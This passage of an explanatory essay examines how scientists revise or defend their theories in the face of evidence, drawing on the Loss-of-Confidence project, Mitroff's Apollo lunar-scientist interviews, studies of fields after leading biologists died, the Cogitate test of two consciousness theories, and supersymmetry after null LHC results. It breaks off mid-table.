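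Researchers who analyse data themselves also respond to results that support their views. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* describes teams of researchers who each tested whether religious people report higher well-being. Beforehand, 74% of the teams thought this likely, and afterwards 95% did. About 45% of the teams became more confident, 10% became less confident, and the rest did not change their rating. Teams that already held the highest rating could not go higher, so the survey cannot show whether they were resistant to changing their views.

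### Authors who gave up their own findings

None of these studies had researchers judge evidence against work they had staked their reputation on. The project that came closest invited psychologists to disown their own results. Dana Carney had co-written a well-known paper on "power posing", the idea that standing in an expansive posture makes people feel and act more powerful. The project began after she published a statement saying she no longer believed in the effects and revealing new details about how the study was done.

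Rohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, then appealed for similar statements from any area of psychology. An author had to have reported a new empirical finding, lost confidence in its central result, and taken responsibility for the problem that led to this. Rohrer writes in Social Science Space (2021) that barely anybody submitted a statement, although almost everybody agreed the project was urgently needed. After more than a year of repeated requests, the project had 13 statements.

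Thirteen psychologists responded to an appeal for researchers to say that they had lost confidence in one of their own findings. More than half of their statements involved p-hacking, which means trying out different analyses and reporting the ones that reach statistical significance. Others described statistical models that did not fit the question, or conclusions that did not follow from the data. Such errors are painful to admit because they reflect on the researcher's competence as well as the theory. The statements show that scientists can admit them, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many psychologists had lost confidence in a finding and read the appeal.

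Rohrer and colleagues also anonymously surveyed scientists across several disciplines. They found that scientists had surprisingly often lost confidence in one of their own findings but had rarely told the public. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists mostly deceive themselves, because motivated reasoning, as Kunda describes it, would have left these scientists sincerely convinced. They had changed their minds and kept quiet, as scientists would if they feared for their reputation or saw no reward in a public correction.

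However, authors who had explained away every objection to an old finding would have honestly said that they had never lost confidence in it, and an anonymous survey offers no way to tell them from authors whose findings were sound. The project also asked authors to take responsibility, which favoured those who had found a mistake in their own work. Authors who still think their study was well done, but whose finding has since failed to replicate in other laboratories, have fewer mistakes to admit and perhaps more reason to defend the work.

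## Moon researchers after Apollo, and fields whose leading biologists died

Unlike these psychologists, Ian Mitroff of the University of Pittsburgh's business school followed established scientists for several years while evidence came in about theories they were committed to. Between 1969 and 1972, he studied scientists who were working on the Apollo moon rocks. Much later, three economists measured what happened to fields of biology after their leading scientists died.

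### Interviews between Moon landings

Mitroff wanted to know whether some scientists were so committed to a theory of the Moon before the first landing, Apollo 11, that they would keep it whatever the rocks showed. He interviewed 43 scientists, according to *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), the American Institute of Physics' guide to his archive. He questioned each of them four times as successive missions returned.

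In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, a report on the project for NASA, Mitroff says he asked everyone which scientists were most committed to their pet hypotheses and least likely to change their minds because of Apollo. People repeatedly named the same three scientists, whose names he did not publish. Colleagues also chose these three as the best examples of bold theorists who go far beyond the data. They put careful experimenters at the other extreme, and those experimenters tended to dismiss such theorising as "finger-painting in the sky".

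Mitroff then had the scientists rate the three theorists, a careful experimenter, someone in between and themselves on ten seven-point scales. Their average ratings on three of the scales were:

| | Biased or impartial | Rigid or flexible | Creative or unimaginative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three theorists | Two markedly biased, one moderately biased | Two moderately rigid, one neither | One extremely creative, two markedly creative |
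| The scientist in between | Neither | Moderately flexible | Markedly creative |
| The careful experimenter | Neither | Moderately rigid | Neither |
| The raters themselves | Moderately impartial | Markedly flexible | Moderately creative |

Over three years, the scientists saw virtually no shift in the three theorists' positions on the hypotheses they had long defended. But the same scientists had earlier named these theorists as the most stubborn, and may have overlooked small changes, so their judgments are better evidence of the theorists' reputation than of their beliefs. Mitroff also asked every scientist how likely each hypothesis was, and the theorists' own answers would better show how confident they were. Mitroff and Mason (1974), in *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions*, used such answers to assess what the missions had contributed.

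Mitroff also had no record of what anyone believed before the first samples arrived, and had to rely on what colleagues remembered. The archive dates the first tape to 25 November 1969, four months after Apollo 11 brought back its rocks.

Colleagues rated the careful experimenter about as rigid as the theorists, so the ratings do not show that the theorists were unusually rigid. Nearly all the scientists laughed at the idea of an unbiased observer, but on average they rated themselves as moderately impartial and markedly flexible, so they seem to have believed that bias mainly affected other people.

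The interviews contain evidence for several of the rival explanations of persistence. One scientist told Mitroff that people unconsciously give less priority to data that go against them, which is close to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. Another said, "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in." If that was true of the three theorists, their private confidence could have fallen while their public positions stayed the same, as may have happened with William Henry Bragg in the dispute about X-rays.

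### What the rocks showed

It is also unclear whether the theorists ought to have changed their minds. According to Astronomy's *Giant Impact Hypothesis*, a main goal of Apollo was to decide between three theories of the Moon's origin. In the capture theory, the Moon formed elsewhere and the Earth's gravity later caught it. In the co-formation theory, the two bodies grew side by side. In the fission theory, which O'Neill (1991) traces to George Darwin's work of 1879, the Moon split off from the Earth.

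Scientists had their first results within weeks. BBC Science Focus' *The origin of the Moon* describes a report from August 1969 that the rocks were rich in elements with high melting points, such as titanium, and poor in elements that boil away easily, such as sodium and potassium, which suggested strong heating. Any theory also had to explain why the Moon has such a small core and why the Earth and Moon together have so much spin. Each of the three theories had a problem. Fission required the young Earth to spin much faster than the present motion of the two bodies allows. Capture required a very unlikely encounter. Co-formation did not explain why the Moon ended up with so little iron. In the mid-1970s, researchers were still drawing opposite conclusions from the chemistry of the same rocks.

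William Hartmann and Donald Davis in 1975, and Alastair Cameron and William Ward in 1976, proposed that the Moon formed from debris after a large body struck the young Earth. Cameron was one of the scientists Mitroff had interviewed. The giant-impact theory became the leading theory in the mid-1980s, and most specialists still prefer it, though they argue about the details.

When Mitroff was conducting his interviews, the theory that later won acceptance was not among the three available, so a scientist could reasonably have kept the same view. Suppose someone gave capture a credence of 0.6 and the other two theories 0.2 each, and the rocks had a probability of 0.1 under all three. Capture would stay at 0.6, because neither rival explained the rocks any better. Now suppose a fourth theory appears, which the scientist would have given 0.05 before seeing the rocks, and under which the rocks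 had a probability of 0.8. Capture then falls to about 0.42 and the new theory rises to 0.30. Refusing to change one's view would have been a clear sign of overconfidence only after 1975.

Harold Urey, a famous advocate of capture, did change his position. A Nobel laureate in chemistry, he was a major supporter of the crewed missions to the Moon, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Harold Clayton Urey* (2024). He defended capture before the missions flew, in *The Capture Hypothesis of the Origin of the Moon* (Urey, 1966), and still favoured it in 1972. But *The deficiency of siderophile elements in the Moon* (Urey and O'Keefe, 1977) proposed that the Moon had formed from the Earth's mantle. Siderophile elements are metals such as nickel that sink with iron. The Earth's crust lacks them because they went into its core. The Moon also lacks them but has hardly any core, so its material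 may have come from the Earth after the Earth's core formed. Urey was by then in his eighties, and O'Keefe had long favoured fission.

Mitroff interviewed both men but kept the three theorists anonymous, so his report does not show whether Urey was one of them. A three-year study could easily have recorded Urey as immovable, because he changed his mind about five years after the interviews ended.

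### The case for stubborn scientists

Mitroff did not consider commitment a defect, and many of his interviewees defended it. One told him, "Bias has a role to play in science and it serves it well." They argued that colleagues will never hear parts of an argument unless someone makes the strongest possible case for each side, and that scientists need an emotional stake to get through years of difficult and bureaucratic work. Mitroff granted that many of these reasons might be rationalisations. But he concluded that science advances through a heated contest in which each scientist tests their own discoveries against a rival's, and that removing bias might remove much of the energy behind that contest.

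Mitroff wanted limits on bias. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he paired the familiar ideals of science with opposites that scientists also follow. For example, scientists are supposed to judge claims impersonally, but they also judge them by who made them. Davis (2007) quotes Mitroff as saying that if any one norm went unrestrained, "science would probably collapse".

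The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper had made similar arguments. Kuhn thought that disagreement keeps scientists exploring several promising theories, and that this makes some irrational stubbornness acceptable. Popper, who is famous for urging scientists to try to refute their theories, nevertheless wrote that science needs a limited amount of dogmatism. He argued that unless people defend old theories tenaciously, rival theories never face a serious test.

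The history of the Moon theories both supports and weakens this argument. The geologist Reginald Daly suggested in 1946 that an impact formed the Moon, and a NASA bibliography describes his paper as "long overlooked". An idea without a determined champion can disappear for decades. But the champions of capture, fission and co-formation kept only those three ideas alive, and the impact theory that replaced them owed little to their persistence.

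### A model of a biased group

Philosophers have tried to find out when stubbornness helps by simulating groups of learners. The model described by Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, has two slot machines. The better one pays out 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Each simulated scientist keeps a count of successes and failures for each machine and estimates its payout rate as

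successes / (successes + failures)

They start with small random counts, so they disagree at first. In every round, each of them plays the machine they currently think better 1,000 times and shares the result with the whole group. An unbiased scientist adds everyone's results to the count. A biased one may ignore a colleague's result, and accepts it with probability

p = λ^t

where λ is how probable the scientist would have thought that result beforehand, and t is the strength of the bias. If λ is 0.1, a scientist with t = 0.25 accepts the result 56% of the time, and one with t = 0.5 accepts it 32% of the time. With t = 0 there is no bias. Scientists always accept their own results.

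Gabriel and O'Connor tried values of t up to 0.75 and found that groups with more bias agreed on the better machine more often. Unbiased groups go wrong when early bad luck on the better machine persuades everyone to abandon it, because nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. Biased scientists who favor the better machine take longer to give it up, and the evidence they produce in the meantime eventually convinces the others.

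The drawback is that bias slows agreement. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased had still not agreed after 30,000. In another version, the simulated scientists always rejected results that seemed too improbable to them. When the cut-off was strict enough, groups often split permanently into two camps, and fewer individuals ended up with true beliefs.

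These results depend on a large supply of evidence. Stubbornness helps in the model by delaying agreement until there is enough data to settle the matter, and each simulated scientist collects 30 million data points over 30,000 rounds. The random error in a single test of 1,000 plays is about 16 times the difference between the machines. To detect that difference reliably, a group would need about two million plays on each machine, or 2,000 tests. At one test of each machine per decade, that would take 20,000 years. A real experiment can be far more decisive than one round of the model, but without experiments stubborn scientists can only prolong a disagreement, because there will be no new evidence to show which theory is better.

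The model also depends on scientists being stubborn about different things. If nearly everyone in a field favours the same theory, their bias protects that theory from criticism and does little for its rivals. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) supports this worry with experiments on people. Groups whose members began with a shared error earned less and made worse predictions, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own error. In a talk at the LSE, the philosopher Kevin Zollman described a similar weakness in his own simulations. Biased communities could do better than unbiased ones, but small changes in who was connected to whom could turn excellent results into terrible ones.

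The simulation also makes false confidence look more useful than it is by assuming that scientists only test the option they believe is best. Both options then stay under study only if some scientists are wrong about which is better. Real scientists can work on a theory they consider unlikely, and funding bodies can pay them to. This gives a field the variety Kuhn wanted without anyone being overconfident.

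Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether their result carries over to real groups. Even if it does, it would mean that colleagues benefit from stubborn scientists' overconfidence, not that those scientists judge the evidence correctly.

### Planck's remark

Max Planck, the German physicist who started quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance not because its opponents are convinced, but "because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up". If he was right, older scientists should accept new theories more slowly than younger ones.

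In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's remark against the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution in Britain. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical history, they used the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869. Among the large majority who accepted the theory by 1869, age in 1859 did not predict how quickly they did so. But the small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. The journal's report that age had no influence on acceptance is therefore nearly right, but it omits this difference. Planck's remark may apply to the last few opponents of a theory, but it does not describe how most scientists came to accept evolution.

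Hektoen International also mentions a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, earlier than younger ones. By contrast, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education describes researchers who concluded that younger scientists are more tolerant of novelty in their work. But scientists can try out a new idea without giving up an old one, so this finding does not directly test Planck's claim.

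Age is a poor measure of how much a scientist's identity is tied to a theory. A 60-year-old botanist who had never written about the origin of species had less to lose by accepting Darwin's theory than a 40-year-old botanist who had published against it. Historians could instead compare scientists who had published against Darwin with those who had opposed him only in private.

### When a leading biologist dies

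Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the other half of Planck's remark, that a field changes when its leading figures die. Among 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61, and 185 died suddenly.

To identify each star's fields, they took the papers from the five years before the star's death on which the star was last author, the position that usually marks the head of a laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm used by the medical database PubMed found other articles on similar topics, and these formed a subfield. For example, the algorithm returned 72 articles related to a 1998 *Science* paper by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. The method gave 3,076 small subfields.

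Azoulay and colleagues matched the subfields of stars who had died to 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. The papers used for each match had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the stars were within five years of each other in age. Papers had appeared at similar rates in both groups of subfields until the death, so any later difference is probably an effect of the death. They left the stars' own papers out of these counts.

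| Papers published in the subfield | Change after the star's death, relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By anyone | +5% (may be due to chance) |
| By people who had written papers with the star | −21% |
| By people who had not | +9% |
| By people who had not, among the 1% most cited papers | +38% |
| By people who had not, among the least cited quarter | −3% (may be due to chance) |

Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and many did not cite the star. They did not publish more in total, so they had apparently switched from other topics.

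Azoulay and colleagues found that hardly any of the stars could have kept newcomers out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more eminent stars, those with many citations. It rose by only 4% after the deaths of the others, and that smaller rise may be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. A star's collaborators could also keep newcomers away. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers increased by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on the grant panels, and there was no detectable increase where more of them had.

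Azoulay and colleagues conclude that their results support Planck's remark, but they measured who published, not what anyone believed. A star who judged all the evidence correctly could deter newcomers just as much as a dogmatic one. Planck was talking about people who opposed a truth, and there is no sign that these stars were wrong. The newcomers' papers generally did not overturn what the subfield had accepted. The star's collaborators published less after the death, but this doesn't show that they had given up the star's ideas, because they had also lost a research partner.

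The deaths of younger stars accounted for most of the effect, and for older stars it was small and uncertain. This also counts against the idea that scientists become more dogmatic as they invest more of their careers in a theory, because the deaths of the oldest stars should then have freed their fields most. However, older stars may have been less dominant by the time they died, which would hide any effect of their dogmatism.

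Dominance and excess confidence can still go together. Mitroff's three theorists impressed their colleagues as brilliant but also offended them by how aggressively they defended their theories. Such behavior may lead some outsiders to avoid a field. Those outsiders never raise their objections, so everyone in the field, including people with no theory of their own to defend, hears less criticism and may become more confident than the evidence warrants.

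Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to sciences organised differently from biomedicine. Where research depends on expensive shared equipment, as in experimental particle physics, they expect insiders to take over when a leader dies. Where people work alone or in very small groups, they think fields may change more easily.

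## Rival consciousness theorists who agreed on a test

Mitroff had no record of what the Moon scientists believed before the first rocks arrived, so he could not say how much the rocks should have changed their minds. A group of consciousness researchers avoided that problem in a project called Cogitate, which began in 2018. Before anyone collected the data, supporters of two rival theories and neutral colleagues agreed on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory, a method known as adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised the project and, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), saw the method as an alternative to "angry science". Both theories failed part of the test, and each theory's leading supporters continued to defend it.

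### Two theories and one experiment

Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories of consciousness and a 2024 count, with looser criteria, of more than 200. Researchers have mostly tested their own theories.

Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory. They hold that the brain processes most sensory information without our awareness. In their view, we become conscious of something when a network of cells, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. They call this burst "ignition".

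Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin developed integrated information theory. He starts from features of experience, such as its richness and unity, and asks what kind of physical system could have them. His answer is a network whose parts influence one another so thoroughly that splitting it would lose something. A quantity called phi measures how far a network meets this condition. Tononi and his colleagues think that the best candidate in the human brain lies towards the back of the cortex, and that consciousness does not need the prefrontal cortex.

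Scientists can hardly test either theory's core idea directly, so the project's planners concentrated on testing each theory's predictions about where and when the brain should be active. Dehaene represented the workspace theory, while Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented integrated information theory. With three neutral leaders, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, they preregistered the study, putting its predictions and analyses on record before the results were in. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues later published the plan in a journal as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023).

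Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, and recorded from 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. All 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when a particular target appeared. The team concentrated its analysis on images irrelevant to the current task, so that they would not mistake brain activity from doing the task for activity from consciously seeing the image. For the two larger groups, they tuned their methods on a third of the participants and ran the real test on the rest.

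Ferrante and colleagues write that theory-neutral teams did all the research, but the separation was not complete. According to the list of contributions on the project's website, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Boly headed one of the three sites that recorded from patients and was a methodological adviser, as was a collaborator of Dehaene's. This probably did little harm, because other people collected and analysed the data.

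### What held and what failed

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back, and adding prefrontal activity should not help. Held. | In the prefrontal cortex too. Held for the kind of image, but largely failed for its orientation. |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is on screen. Held, though not for orientation. | One burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. The second was missing. |
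| Which areas act in step? | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. Failed. | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly. Failed on the agreed measure, but held on one added later. |

A computer analyzing the electrode recordings could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using activity at the back of the brain, and about 70% of the time using activity in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the prefrontal cortex did carry information about images that people had no reason to attend to, as Dehaene had predicted.

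His most serious failed prediction concerned the moment when an image vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the agreed pattern of two bursts. A looser search found the pattern at one electrode, but the bursts came earlier than predicted. Weak instruments can't easily explain this, because the same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when images appeared.

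Tononi's group had predicted that visual areas would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the synchrony was brief and at lower frequencies than they had specified. Their prediction about duration succeeded, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long an image lasted.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

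### How the theorists responded

Melloni presented the results in June 2023 to more than 800 people in New York. The New York Times (2023) reported that Dehaene said he was "quite happy" with them, and that Boly had the impression that they confirmed the predictions of integrated information theory.

Their written responses, which *Nature* published in a supplement to the paper, are more careful. Dehaene (2025) granted that some results challenge his theory but wrote that they "do not seem insurmountable given experimental limitations". He was not surprised that orientation was hard to detect, since each electrode pools tens of thousands of neurons and he thinks prefrontal cells with different functions are intermingled. He blamed the missing second burst on a different auxiliary assumption, that people stayed conscious of each image until it disappeared. He thought they had probably noticed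 the image, moved on to other thoughts and never attended to its disappearance.

The protocol had partly anticipated this. In his lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) quotes its wording, which predicted a second burst "if this offset is consciously detected". The experimenters had checked that people were aware of the images, but not that they noticed them vanish. Dehaene also says plainly that the prediction did not work, and adds that it was "NOT a core prediction" of his theory. But by the agreed criteria its failure was the biggest challenge to the theory, and Ferrante and colleagues describe it that way.

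Dehaene then took the unusual step of testing his excuse, together with Melloni and two other colleagues. In *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, they used the fact that people are slow to respond to one thing while their mind is still busy with another. Participants made a decision about a sound that came close to when an image appeared or disappeared. The image's appearance delayed their responses even when the image was irrelevant, while its disappearance delayed them much less, and less consistently.

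We would expect this if people had lost interest in the images by the time they vanished. It makes Dehaene's repair more credible, much as finding Neptune vindicated Le Verrier's. A supporter of integrated information theory could still object that the delay measures when the mind is busy, not when it is conscious. The claim that these are the same comes largely from the workspace theory.

In their response, Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the experiment had not confirmed their prediction about synchrony, and suggested that they might have named the wrong frequency range. But they mostly blamed the measurements. Only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas they cared about, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The team had also relaxed the agreed rule for choosing electrodes, which let in some that did not stay active. Both complaints are accurate. The supplement lists the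 rule change among the team's departures from the plan, and the pandemic limited the study to 34 patients when the team wanted 50.

Their account of their successes is harder to defend. They wrote that the results support the claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex unnecessary. But the experimenters only recorded brain activity, without switching any region off, and showed no images that people failed to see, so they could not tell which activity consciousness requires. Dehaene adds that visual cells keep responding to images even under anaesthesia, so he too would have predicted lasting activity at the back of the brain, as unconscious processing. If he is right, that result was about equally likely under both theories and should not make anyone more confident in one over the other.

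Both camps accepted the results they liked and found fault with the measurements behind the others, as Mahoney's referees had done. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since poor instruments hide real signals more often than they create false ones. But that doesn't explain why Dehaene, in his response, counts the brief link between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex as a success without mentioning that the team found it only after the agreed measure had detected nothing. The team had a sensible reason for trying another measure, because the agreed one is sensitive to noise, and they labelled the new result exploratory.

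A separate reply from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the experiment could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is correct, but it was also true when Dehaene endorsed the design.

### Who might change their mind

Kahneman said that adversarial collaborations can be worthwhile even if the adversaries do not change their minds. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who recalls this in Nautilus, thinks a theory's main proponents are very unlikely to change theirs whatever the outcome, but that everyone else might, and that this can move the field forward.

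Researchers could test Seth's claim by asking colleagues outside both camps how confident they are in each theory before and after such results, as McDiarmid did with psychologists and replications. So far there are only impressions. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, told The New York Times (2025) that the challenges did not seem to have "done anything to the theories".

Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and Boly all co-authored the *Nature* paper, and they conceded in its summary that the results substantially challenge key tenets of both theories. Few scientists sign such a statement about their own work. Koch also lost a bet he had made in 1998, when he wagered the philosopher David Chalmers some fine wine that scientists would find a clear marker of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. On the night of the results he gave Chalmers a 1978 Madeira, then offered to repeat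 the bet for 2048 at double the stakes.

### The open letter

The project was meant to make the field less quarrelsome, but in September 2023, three months after the New York event, Lau and others published an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Lau had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and judged that it did not test the theories meaningfully. The letter's critics of the theory objected that the theory implies even plants might be slightly conscious, and that the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

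The letter's signatories were right that the core of the theory went untested, as Ferrante and colleagues say. But the same is true of the workspace theory, which the signatories did not call pseudoscience. Supporters of integrated information theory had also just named in advance a result that would count against it and then reported that the result had occurred, which pseudoscientists seldom do. Seth and a colleague thought the charge of pseudoscience was unwarranted, though they also criticized how the theory's supporters defended it.

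Lau also had a professional interest in the outcome, though that does not make him wrong. The dispute shows that a careful protocol does little to commit people who never agreed to it.

More tests are under way. In Cogitate's second experiment, people play a video game while faces drift past, some of which they fail to notice, so the team can compare conscious with unconscious processing. By February 2026, according to Dehaene, the team had published only the first experiment. A project called INTREPID tests integrated information theory against two other rivals, and Seth, who had a small part in it, wrote in April 2025 that results would come soon. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in monkeys and mice of the two theories Cogitate compared. Animal experiments allow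 researchers to interfere with brain activity as well as record it, which would address the complaint that Cogitate found only correlations.

### What an agreement in advance can do

Preregistration makes it hard for scientists to misstate afterwards what they predicted or planned. With no preregistered plan, Festinger and his colleagues were free to decide afterwards which of Mrs Martin's conversations counted as recruiting. Dehaene can argue that the second burst did not matter much, but he can't deny that he predicted it. Readers can also see every departure from the plan, such as the added measure of connectivity, and discount it if they wish.

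A theorist working alone may preregister an easy prediction. In an adversarial collaboration, a rival must also approve the test, so the two sides have to look for a point on which they disagree.

Rival theorists who agree on a test may also end up testing other people's theories. Several theories place the content of visual experience in the prefrontal cortex, and others place it at the back of the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that a failed test like Cogitate's counts against "a class of prediction" and not a theory. A failed prediction therefore weakens several theories at once, and a successful one doesn't favour any of them over the others.

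The agreement also fixed which results would challenge a theory, but not how far anyone's confidence should fall. For a supporter of the workspace theory, that depends on how sure they were of the auxiliary assumption that people would notice the images vanish. Someone who was sure of it should lose far more confidence than someone who had doubted it, but both could sign the same protocol and give the same explanation after the result. To tell them apart, the organisers would have had to record beforehand how sure each was.

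Cogitate can't show whether Dehaene or Tononi's group engaged in motivated reasoning, because people with strong, honest priors would also have blamed the measurements. Organisers of future tests could ask the theorists and some neutral experts to record, before and after the results, how likely they think the method is to miss a real effect. If only the theorists' estimates jumped after an unwelcome result, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

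### Where there is no experiment

The test depended on the theories disagreeing about something that instruments could record within a few years. Even then, the planners had to test where in the brain each theory places consciousness rather than its central idea. Neutral laboratories cannot help decide between two theories that differ only in ways nobody can observe for a century.

Even without an experiment, rivals could agree on what would count for or against a theory, such as a calculation that should give a particular result or a proof that the theory contradicts itself. They could also ask neutral experts to judge whether an argument had succeeded. But Cogitate's neutral teams only had to know how to record and analyse brain activity. Judging an argument in a difficult theory usually takes years of training in that theory, and few people are still neutral by then.

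Theorists can write down their credence at any time, along with the date and the developments that would change it. Koch did roughly this with his 25-year bet, which required no laboratory, and he honored it when it came due. The bet worked because it had a deadline, since a theorist who never says when the evidence should arrive cannot lose such a bet.

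## Supersymmetry and the null results at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2000, physicists meeting in Copenhagen bet on whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that collides protons, would reveal the particles that supersymmetry predicts. Theorists had proposed supersymmetry in the early 1970s, almost forty years before the LHC could test it, and the LHC could test only part of what the theory allows. Experimenters have found none of the particles. Many physicists have lost interest, but some leading theorists still believe in the theory, and a philosopher and a physicist have calculated that believers should have lost only a little confidence.

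### Why physicists expected partner particles

Elementary particles are either fermions, such as the electrons and quarks that make up matter, or bosons, such as the photons that carry light. In a supersymmetric theory, every known particle has a partner in the other class. The electron's partner is the selectron, a quark's is a squark, and the partner of the gluon, which carries the strong force, is the gluino. If the symmetry were exact, a selectron would weigh the same as an electron and physicists would have found it long ago. So if supersymmetry is true, something must break the symmetry and make the partners heavier.

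Supersymmetry does not fix how much heavier the partner particles are than the known ones. Physicists express masses as energies, in GeV (a proton weighs about 1 GeV) or TeV (1,000 GeV). Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, note that the partners could weigh anything up to about 10^18 GeV, the scale at which quantum effects of gravity become important. D'Onofrio and Moortgat (2025), in *Supersymmetry, Part II (Experiment)*, also write that the theory does not require supersymmetry to appear at the LHC's energies. Physicists expected it there for other reasons.

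The most direct reason was naturalness. In the Standard Model, the established theory of the known particles, quantum effects add corrections to the mass of the Higgs boson, and these grow with the highest energy at which the theory holds. If it held up to 10^18 GeV, the corrections would have to cancel to about thirty digits to leave the Higgs boson at its actual 125 GeV. Naturalness is the principle that a good theory should not need such coincidences. In a supersymmetric theory, each particle's correction nearly cancels its partner's, but the remainder grows with the partner's mass. A rough measure of the coincidence that remains is

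tuning ≈ (partner mass / Z boson mass)²

The Z boson has a mass of 91 GeV. Explaining that mass would require fine-tuning of one part in 10 if superpartners had masses of 290 GeV, one part in 120 at 1 TeV, and one part in about 1,100 at 3 TeV.

Another reason was dark matter, the invisible matter that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. The lightest partner could be stable and hard to detect, as dark matter must be. Dawid and Wells give its mass in two popular versions as 1.1 TeV and 2.3 TeV.

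The strengths of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, which change with energy, also gave physicists a reason to expect superpartners near 1 TeV. In the early 1990s they extrapolated precise measurements from LEP, the collider that preceded the LHC, to higher energies. If superpartners existed near 1 TeV, the three strengths would meet almost exactly at about 2 × 10^16 GeV, as expected in grand unified theories, which treat the three forces as forms of a single force. But the meeting point depends only weakly on the superpartners' masses, and superpartners a thousand to a million times heavier would also fit.

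Only naturalness required superpartners within the LHC's reach. A null result therefore gave physicists who believed in supersymmetry because of naturalness much more reason to doubt it than it gave those who believed in it because of the force strengths.

### How the expected masses rose

In 1988 the physicists Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice used naturalness to set upper limits on the masses of superpartners. If fine-tuning of at most one part in 10 was acceptable, superpartners that do not feel the strong force should weigh 100 to 200 GeV, while those that do could exceed 1 TeV. They thought the case for supersymmetry at these energies would be much weaker if experimenters found nothing below the limits.

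LEP's experimenters found no supersymmetric particles, and most hopes moved to the LHC. Physicists also raised their limits on the particles' masses. The largest acceptable mass grows as the square root of the coincidence one will tolerate, so a physicist who accepts one part in 1,000 instead of one in 10 can raise it tenfold. By the late 1990s some physicists accepted one part in 20. According to Woit's *Not Ever Wrong* (2016), the Nobel laureate David Gross argued that year that one part in 100 or 1,000 was no problem. *Supersymmetry Washes Out at the Large Hadron Collider*, in Scientific American, describes theorists raising their predicted masses after each null result, over several generations of colliders.

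Theorists who raise the expected masses of supersymmetric particles after null results should also become less confident in supersymmetry, as they should with any theory revised to fit contrary evidence. The published limits do not show whether they did.

The LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, look mostly for collisions in which some momentum seems to be missing, because the lightest superpartner would escape undetected. Sekmen (2025), *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, recalls that the CMS team "greeted the first data with high expectations". The table gives some of the limits the experiments have set instead of finding superpartners. The ATLAS figures come from Greco (2026), *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, and the newest CMS figures come from CMS Collaboration (2026), *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production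 in final states*.

| Partner particle | Excluded up to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 2.25 TeV | Greco |
| Squarks that are partners of the up, down, strange and charm quarks | 1.7 TeV | Greco |
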